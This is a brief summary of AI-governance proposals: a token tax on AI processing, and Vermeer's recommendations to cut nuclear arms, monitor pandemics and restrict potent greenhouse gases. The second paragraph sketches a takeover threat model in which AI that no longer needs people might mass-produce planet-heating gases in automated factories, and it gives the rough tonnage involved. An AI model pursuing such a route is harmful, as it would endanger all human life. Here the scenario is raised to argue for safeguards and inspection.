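*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. Norway's experience supports acting early. But a token tax could also make countries more like petrostates, because it would give governments an income that didn't depend on workers. The tax would protect people better if the law required governments to pay them the money directly and courts could enforce the payments.

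Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, improving monitoring for pandemics and restricting chemicals that strongly heat the planet, all of which would help whether or not AI still needed people. His team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of the most potent greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could make Earth uninhabitable. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing production on that scale if they could get into the automated factories.
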